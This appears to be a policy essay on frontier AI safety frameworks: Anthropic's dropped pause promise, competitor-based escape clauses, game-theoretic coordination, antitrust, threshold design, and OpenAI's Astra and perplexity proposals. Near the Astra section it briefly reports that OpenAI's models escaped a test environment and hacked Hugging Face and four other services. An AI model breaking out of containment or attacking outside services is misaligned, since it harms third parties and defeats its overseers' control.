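According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

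They were rather negative at first and became more positive after studying the new risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic can revise, but their verdict is still mixed. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. This worries them less than it worries others because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open.

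The three options leave out some possibilities. Anthropic could have promised a shorter pause, or kept the general promise and let an outside body judge whether the conditions for an exception were met. Either would have been weaker than the 2023 promise but stronger than a list of goals.

Critics objected to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic act as agreed even if that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He writes that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. Since Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, he regards it as a plan that people have to trust Anthropic to follow.

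The documents offer some support to both sides. Anthropic always said it would revise the policy, and the board had the power to do so. But Anthropic presented the pause as unilateral and as the policy's most notable feature, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The escape clause doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, because it applied when a reckless competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before any such emergency, without invoking the clause.

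### Discovery, weakness or a change of mind

Anthropic did learn some things about the world after 2023. The clearest example is that its tests were ambiguous, since nobody could have known how the biological trials would turn out. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Ambiguous tests are a reason to change how the company decides that it has crossed a threshold, but they don't show that it should continue once it has.

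The slow response of governments was also new information, at least compared with the hopes of 2023. Karnofsky says, however, that it was not a recent discovery and did not prompt the revision. The slow response supports the collective-action argument, because a pause does more good if it leads to regulation than if rivals ignore it.

The difficulty of the higher safeguards was much less of a surprise. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company would probably find some of them difficult or impossible to achieve alone. This difficulty is also not an argument against pausing, because the original promise was to pause when safeguards could not keep up.

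Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends on how rivals respond, and Anthropic had no new measurement of that. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, largely accept its reasoning, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse. But Anthropic had already considered the risk from dangerous rivals in 2023, and had rejected it as a reason not to pause except in an extreme emergency. By 2026 it gave that risk far more weight, mainly because its judgement had changed.

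"We would not pause" can therefore be a decision or a prediction. If Anthropic's leaders think a pause would do harm, they are stating a decision, and they should defend it by comparing the risks of pausing and continuing. If they think a pause would be right but expect commercial pressure to prevent it, they are predicting their own conduct, as Professor Procrastinate does. Dropping the promise would then stop people from relying on it, but failing to pause would still be wrong.

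Karnofsky's main argument is of the first kind, since he thinks pausing under the old rules would have been a mistake. But he also worries that the people judging the tests would be under pressure to find models below the thresholds, and this is a prediction that they would give in. It is a good reason to have the tests judged by people who would not lose from a pause, but a weaker reason to abolish the pause.

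Time inconsistency explains much of the rest. By 2026, the promise had already brought some of its benefits, but its drawbacks were still to come. Anthropic had built stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But this explanation is incomplete because it assumes people responded to the threat of a pause. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure inside Anthropic came from having a public goal that staff would be embarrassed to miss. If he is right, the Roadmap may preserve much of the benefit.

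### What makes a commitment credible

In the training example, suppose A has a 60% chance of waiting for safeguards. Training then carries a 1.5% risk, more than the 1% from not training. If A could bind itself firmly enough to raise that chance to 90%, the risk would fall to 0.75%, and training would become the safer choice. A commitment can have that effect only if it changes what A's leaders will want to do, or are able to do, when keeping it means giving something up.

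A company that has spent its money on the assumption of continuous growth may be unable to afford a pause, even if it wants one. This is why Anthropic's 2023 promise about its finances mattered. thezvi complains that under version 3.0 nothing ensures that Anthropic will remain able to stop in practice.

Outsiders also need to be able to tell when the promise applies. A promise to delay release until a named outside laboratory has finished its tests leaves less room for argument than a promise to "pause if the model is too dangerous", which is open to dispute just when the company most wants to continue.

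Breaking the promise must have worse consequences than keeping it. In the earlier example, A could avoid 0.3 points of risk by breaking its promise to pause. But if B would respond by dropping safeguards, adding 0.5 points, A would do better to keep the promise. Williams and Freund worry about a similar consequence, that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat. Such consequences deter a company only if its leaders expect them, and they are easy to underestimate beforehand.

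Finally, the company must not be able to change the rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Kydland and Prescott suggested that economic rules should take effect only after a two-year delay, except in emergencies. Anthropic's procedure did cause some delay, since the revision took about a year of internal work, but the public got no advance notice because Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The board had to approve the change, while the Trust only had to be consulted.

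Two years would be too long for rules about AI, where a safeguard can become obsolete within months. Karnofsky is right that a rigid promise can force a company to do something that no longer helps anyone. Narrow commitments are less likely to do that. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A could also promise a three-month delay, set aside the money in advance and give outsiders six months' notice of any change. That would restrain A much less than an open-ended promise to pause, but B would have more reason to believe it.

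## Writing safety rules that depend on competitors

Developer A can promise to take a precaution if developer B takes it too. This is a conditional commitment, meaning a promise that depends on stated facts. It is easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, because A doesn't have to hold back while B moves ahead. Several developers have also written rules that let them do less on safety if a competitor does less. Both kinds of rule depend on what competitors do, which a developer's own conduct helps determine.

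### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer's model has reached High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

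OpenAI says it would stay more protective "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Only this part of the clause accounts for OpenAI's influence on other companies. In the rest of the clause, OpenAI simply discovers what the competitor has done and adjusts to it, even if the competitor cut its safeguards to keep up with OpenAI.

Requiring a company to stay more protective than its competitors would do some good. If two companies follow this rule, only the one with stronger safeguards can weaken them, and it has to stop while they are still stronger than the other's. But if a third company has weaker safeguards and no such rule, the first two could weaken theirs to just above its level, as long as they judged that the total risk had barely changed.

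OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a planned release. It looks at the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about other companies' safeguards. The conditions in the escape clause don't cover this step, so OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment if the group accepted weaker safeguards because rivals had already raised the baseline. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

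A competitor's release can change how OpenAI protects a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous under its thresholds. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, however many strong models other companies have released since. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed baselines like this one could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

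The clause may not last. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, has no provision for lowering safeguards because of a competitor. But OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the regulatory document in May, so that document did not repeal the clause.

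### Comparisons in other companies' frameworks

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In October 2025, Williams and colleagues compared companies' wording and found that Google DeepMind had removed this sentence a month earlier. The newer version makes the milder point that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. The company also says it may adjust the recommended security for a model if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security.

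This reasoning is good for theft, since a thief who can download an equally capable model gains little by stealing one. But if a measure has little value until everyone adopts it, persuading others to adopt it is very important, and Google DeepMind might help persuade them by adopting it itself. Its clauses include no way to weigh that effect.

Meta built the comparison into its critical threshold, which covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A competitor's release could therefore take Meta's model below the threshold even if Meta changed nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta's releases can also affect other developers. Below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks, which may make it more willing to release models with lighter safeguards. Those models then become part of the baseline for everyone else.

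Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information people already have, including current open-weight models. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, and it gives internet search as an example of a tool. If "existing tools" includes rivals' chatbots, Amazon's baseline rises as rivals release better ones. Williams and colleagues listed six organisations that make such comparisons, but presented that count as a minimum. The other seven organisations with frameworks, including xAI and Nvidia, were not on the list.

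| Developer and version | What a competitor's model can change | Does the developer consider its influence on competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Partly, by staying more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security for model weights | Partly, by noting that some measures need wide adoption |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses the critical threshold | No |
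| Microsoft, February 2025 | The rating of a model's capability | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly whether a model crosses a threshold | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it promises to delay, and how it justifies continuing | Partly, through its example and its conditional promises |

All six companies take competitors' conduct as given in the comparison. None of them promises in these provisions to estimate what competitors would do differently if it kept its own safeguards high.

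### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, sets out the company's own plans alongside industry-wide recommendations that it will not commit to following alone.

For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current protections and expects to meet the industry standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

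Anthropic's recommendations to developers and its own plans differ more for novel weapons. It recommends that developers show that even well-funded teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its present protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

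The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. The recommended standard for such AI covers users backed by powerful states and malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic plans to try unconventional security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also wants its own staff to find more ways around its filters than the outsiders it pays to do so. Staff can work towards these goals, but achieving them all would not prove that Anthropic met the recommended standard.

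The recommended security level also depends on other developers. Anthropic ties it to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. An agreement could therefore make caution easier for everyone who joined it.

### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains Anthropic's conditional commitments. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

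If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

**When competitors are careful.** If all competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell. It will delay development and release until it can. The promise applies only when there is strong evidence about every one of these competitors.

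If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Neither promise to delay applies in the common situation where one close competitor has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. Requiring strong evidence of good safeguards from all competitors is especially demanding. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all of them do is 41% with four competitors and 11% with ten.

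OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about competitors differently. Under its clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor is careless, so they stay in place when nobody knows what a competitor is doing. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that competitors are far behind or careful, so the same uncertainty leaves it free to continue. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

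Anthropic's lead depends partly on its own conduct. Keeping a new model unreleased protects the lead because competitors cannot train on the model's outputs. But Anthropic's published research and sales of its older models could still help competitors catch up, and the promise would then lapse.

Anthropic can also pause when none of these promises applies, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This pause is narrower than the delays in the appendix, which also cover development, but it shows that a company may hold back more than its written promises require.

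### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure changes if Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then cover four more topics:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with competitors'
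- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing further
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This procedure requires Anthropic to explain an argument it might otherwise make quietly, and people outside its management have to accept that argument. Anthropic has no rule like OpenAI's about staying more protective than the careless competitor. Instead, its own list of plans is meant to be a minimum that doesn't change with competitors' behaviour.

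However, the policy has no definition of a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally approve the report, makes judgement calls about what the policy means and so could decide whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

A report could also cover all four topics without estimating how competitors would respond if Anthropic held back. In the original example, A could describe B's model and safeguards accurately and still report a 1.0-point increase in risk instead of 2.2 points.

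### Why "we will if you will" can work

A simple game shows how conditional promises can help. Developers A and B each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or rush ahead. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both safety and profit:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

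Both companies do best if both wait. If B waits, A prefers to wait, because it gets 4 instead of 3. But if B rushes, A prefers to rush, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company is willing to wait if it is sure the other will.

If *p* is the probability that B waits, A expects 4*p* from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing. Waiting is better if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 60%, A would rush even though it would prefer that both companies wait. B might rush for the same reason, and each would then think its doubts about the other had been right.

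Now A promises to wait as long as B does, and to rush as soon as B rushes. If B believes this, and A can detect and respond to a change quickly, B can no longer gain much by rushing while A waits. B also knows that A will not rush first. B must then choose between 4 if both wait and 2 if both rush, so it waits.

A can also go first. If A visibly waits before B chooses, B does better by waiting too. Anthropic's chief executive tried something similar in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them voluntarily. He argued against treating the danger as a fixed probability, because the choices of developers and governments change it.

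This approach depends on B valuing joint caution more than a lead. If rushing alone were worth 5 to B instead of 3, B would rush whatever it expected A to do, unless A could respond before B had gained much. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by rushing but both end up worse off than if both had waited. A company that expects a short lead to become permanent might see its situation this way. A penalty of more than 1 for rushing alone would again make waiting the better choice for B if it expected A to wait.

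### How caution unravels

Even two companies that prefer joint caution can fail to achieve it if they have poor information. Suppose companies A and B each have some chance of wrongly concluding that the other is rushing, and would rush in response. Even if A has seen no sign that B is rushing, it has to consider that B may be rushing because of a false alarm about A.

If A thinks B has a 20% chance of a false alarm, A expects a payoff of 3.2 from waiting and 2.8 from rushing, so it waits. If A thinks the chance is 40%, it expects 2.4 from waiting and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes even though it has had no false alarm itself.

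More competitors make this worse. If there are five developers, and one of them rushing is enough to spoil the result for the others, A has to be two-thirds sure that all four competitors will wait. If their choices are independent, A has to be about 90% sure of each.

Developers find it hard to be that sure of one another. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, competitors could not see into its data centres, so they largely had to take its word for it.

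An escape clause can hurt, but it can also help by making it safer for A to try waiting. If A can switch quickly when B rushes, waiting alone might be worth 1.5 to A instead of 0. A would then need to be only one-third sure that B will wait.

But the clause also gives A an excuse to rush first. If that makes rushing alone less embarrassing, raising its value from 3 to 3.6, A has to be 83% sure that B will wait before it will wait too. The clause would then lead a company that was 75% sure to rush when it would otherwise have waited.

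The clause is more likely to help if A can use it only after B has lowered its safeguards. Before using its clause, OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's old clause, from 2024, also applied if a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so a forecast could be enough. If A and B both had a clause like that, each might use it because it expected the other to.

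OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than its competitors can also fail if companies misjudge each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies follow the rule and both have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, but each underestimates the other's by 10 points. A thinks B is at 70, so it lowers its own safeguards to 71. B thinks A is now at 61 and drops to 62. A then thinks B is at 52 and drops to 53. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation to prevent this, but developers have no common scale for comparing safeguards.

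### Antitrust law and the effort to slow down together

A July 2026 letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, was one attempt to encourage joint caution. Employees cannot bind their companies with a letter, but they can influence what the companies expect of each other. They are also well placed to notice whether a promised pause is happening. If staff at both A and B openly supported slowing down together, each company would have somewhat more reason to trust the other.

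The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement between AI companies to delay new products. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

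Companies can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers need to show more than similar public statements. But it can be legally risky for competitors to tell each other "we will if you will." In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which produced advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had described the terms on which it would end a price war during a call with investors, and the commission treated this as an invitation to a rival to collude.

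A safety motive is not necessarily a defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. An agreement about safety tests might fare better than one about bidding, but companies could not be sure in advance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press. In the assurance game, a waiver might matter because A may need B's test results, release dates and details of its safeguards to know whether B is being careful. Lawyers usually warn competitors against sharing such information. Without it, false alarms are more likely, and both companies have more reason to rush.

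OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of much safety work, since companies can test each other's models and publish safety methods without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A joint delay is harder to arrange without a waiver.

A broad exemption would also be dangerous, because the leading companies could agree to standards that kept out newcomers, or use safety talks to reduce competition on price. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to revise, but it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

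Legislation could avoid the need for an agreement. If a law required both A and B to have certain safeguards before release, neither would have to rely on the other's promise, and a fine could deter either from rushing alone. Anthropic's policy favours a version of this in which outside bodies decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It also calls for countries to harmonise their standards, since developers in a country with weak rules could otherwise undercut the rest. Until such laws exist, any private agreement to slow down, including the shared capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, will raise much the same legal questions.

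### What the EU Code of Practice leaves open

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to comply with the European Union's existing AI Act. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether companies may assess marginal risk relative to their competitors. The Code appears to permit this for security measures, such as protecting model weights, if the comparison is with open models. It is less clear about safety measures, such as filters and monitoring.

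There is good reason to treat weight security and product filters differently. If an equally capable open model is available, there is little point in stealing developer A's weights, but filters on A's popular product can still prevent some misuse and accidents.

The risks from open models are also harder to change than those from competitors' closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall every copy, so A can reasonably take that model's existence as given. A competitor that sells access to a closed model can still strengthen its filters or withdraw the model, and A's conduct may influence whether it does. A rule that allowed A to compare itself with both kinds of model would treat the risks from closed models as permanent too.

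The framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators limits risk to an "acceptable" level, but leaves open whether a competitor's carelessness can make more risk acceptable. OpenAI might be able to use its escape clause to release a model in Europe that would otherwise be too dangerous if European regulators look at how much the model adds to the risk from competitors' models, but not if they look only at the model's total risk.

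OpenAI also cites the Code's test for models that are "similarly safe or safer", which it uses to decide whether to update a model's safety report at its six-monthly check. The test compares models, but it concerns how often OpenAI must update its reports and does not permit OpenAI to weaken safeguards because a competitor has done so.

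## Setting capability thresholds that the developer can influence

Even if a developer removed every mention of competitors from its safety framework, it would still have a lot of influence over whether its models cross a threshold. It writes the threshold, chooses the tests, and decides how to train the models being tested. It also faces the negative consequences if it announces that a model has crossed the threshold.

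### Wording, tests and training

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how general the goal has to be.

Developers also change their tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The same revision replaced a sixfold buffer between models and thresholds with a looser requirement. It also turned the threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and adapt into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but no longer triggered stronger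 safeguards automatically. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, but someone who learns that a model is below the new threshold can't tell whether it would have been below the old one.

Training choices can lower a model's real ability or only its score. If a developer leaves research on dangerous viruses out of the training data, the model may know less about them, and a lower rating would then be accurate. If the developer trains the model to refuse questions about viruses, anyone who gets round the refusals can still use what it knows. Testers therefore need to measure ability with such protections relaxed. OpenAI reported the hacking ability of its Astra model with the access it planned for defensive security work, not with the default settings. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, so testing the default product would mainly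 have measured the safeguards.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Anthropic also cited the pressure Karnofsky described, to find models below the thresholds, as one argument for version 3.0 of its policy. As Williams and Freund summarise it, the serious consequences of declaring a threshold crossed could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk. This can happen without anyone lying, because when evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biological tests, people are likely to ask for another study before accepting an answer that would have serious consequences for them.

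An invented example shows what a company might gain by attaching milder consequences to declaring a model dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model carries a 2% risk with ordinary safeguards. Under a strict rule, a declaration leads to a pause that cuts the risk to 0.5%, but the company makes the declaration in only 30% of the cases where it should. The average risk is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 2%, or 1.55%. Under a mild rule, a declaration leads to modest extra safeguards that cut the risk to 1.5%, and the company makes it in 90% of those cases. The average risk is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 2%, which is also 1.55%.

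The mild rule has the advantage that the public hears about many more of the dangerous models. But if someone with no stake in the result judged the evidence, and this doubled the strict rule's declaration rate to 60%, the average risk would fall to 1.1%. Under the mild rule, the risk would stay above that even if the company declared every dangerous model.

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer commits Anthropic to making such a case, but it also merged this threshold with a much higher one. If the aim was to make it easier to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, removing the lower one worked against that aim.

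Anthropic still takes on some burdens when a model crosses the current threshold for automated research. The model then counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic's conditional promises to delay may apply. Anthropic must also get an outside review if it has heavily redacted the risk report.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic wants this threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in February, April and July 2026.

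| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | One threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, and a higher one for dramatically faster scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or doubling the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation |

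Anthropic explains "doubling" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3× and algorithms become 3× as efficient, so that they need a third of the computing power for the same result. "Effective" scale then grows 9× (3 × 3) in one normal year and 81× (9 × 9) in two. The rate of progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81× in one year.

Now suppose that AI systems take over much of the research and raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3× to 27×, as much as in three normal years. If computing power still grows 3×, the total is 81× and progress has doubled. If the company keeps its computing power flat, the AI systems contribute just as much, but the total is only 27×, one and a half times the normal rate, and the company does not reach the threshold.

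| Growth in computing power over the year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency needed to reach 81× |
|---|---|
| 1× (flat) | 81× |
| 3× | 27× |
| 9× | 9× |

A decision about scaling can therefore determine whether the company reaches the threshold. The effect is probably larger in practice, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and would find a 27× gain harder to achieve if the company's computing power stayed flat.

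To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be at least double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If computing power stayed flat, Anthropic might expect only 3× growth a year without help from AI. Growth of 27× a year would be triple that rate (3 × 3 × 3), but it would still miss the threshold because it is less than double the fastest past rate.

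A company can't cross the threshold just by buying chips. If computing power grew 27× and efficiency the usual 3×, the total would be 81×. But Anthropic also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. If computing power and efficiency each grew 9×, half of the extra progress would come from chips, and Anthropic would have to decide whether automation explained enough of the rest.

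The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or fell. Anthropic reasons that whatever is slowing progress could keep offsetting AI's contribution, so the trend might continue without accelerating. Actual progress is also easier to observe than the progress people would have made without AI.

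This reasoning works well if the slowdown comes from something lasting that the company can't control, such as a shortage of chips. It is weaker if the company has chosen to keep its computing power flat, because it can reverse that choice. In the example, it could go from 27× to 81× by returning to normal growth, even if its models became no better at research. A company that expects to cross the threshold may still be right to slow down, in which case its forecast changes the outcome, as other performative predictions do. Anthropic could make the situation clearer by also reporting how fast it would expect progress to be if its computing power grew normally.

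Anthropic's other test is whether models could replace its research staff. The result doesn't depend on how fast the company scales or whether it actually uses models that way. But models that could do 90% of the work would not pass, even if they allowed the remaining staff to work much faster. Anthropic would then have to rely on the rate of progress, which its decisions about scaling affect.

The threshold also depends on which past period Anthropic uses for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. If the earlier rate is 1, the later rate is 1.9, which is almost double, and automated research isn't needed to explain the increase. Doubling the later rate would require a rate of 3.8.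 Using the fastest past rate helps Anthropic avoid mistaking a new training method for automation, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross after every burst of progress that Anthropic credits to people.

### Astra and the training pause

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day, tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

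By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on the new test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

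These examples cover far fewer than "many" systems, so OpenAI had some room to argue that Astra was below the threshold, but it designated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer:

| Work | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
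| Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | Until it met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved. On August 18, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, however, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure.

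The dates suggest that the incident prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so it probably began by August 4, before the conclusion about Astra. The framework better explains the later restrictions on Astra. Both causes probably contributed to the delay of the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forlini, the company had never before paused parts of its development because of safety concerns. The case shows that a developer will sometimes declare a threshold crossed even when this is expensive. But the incident had already forced OpenAI to slow down and improve its security, so the declaration probably added less expense and delay than it would have at another time. The delay was also short, since OpenAI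 judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release only 25 days after its first announcement. A company facing a pause of a year or more would have a much stronger reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour.

### A shared limit on perplexity

Thresholds like these leave each company to interpret its own wording. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that several companies could use. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In September, he had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

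Language models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first main stage of their training. To measure how well a model does this, testers take text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, so lower values are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

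Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first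 limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Tying the limits to human ability gives developers another way to influence them, since AI products can make people more capable.

Perplexity can reveal changes that a company might not otherwise make public. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But as Pachocki acknowledges, publishing the figures also shows competitors how far ahead or behind they are. In some models of a race, knowing this makes developers take more risks.

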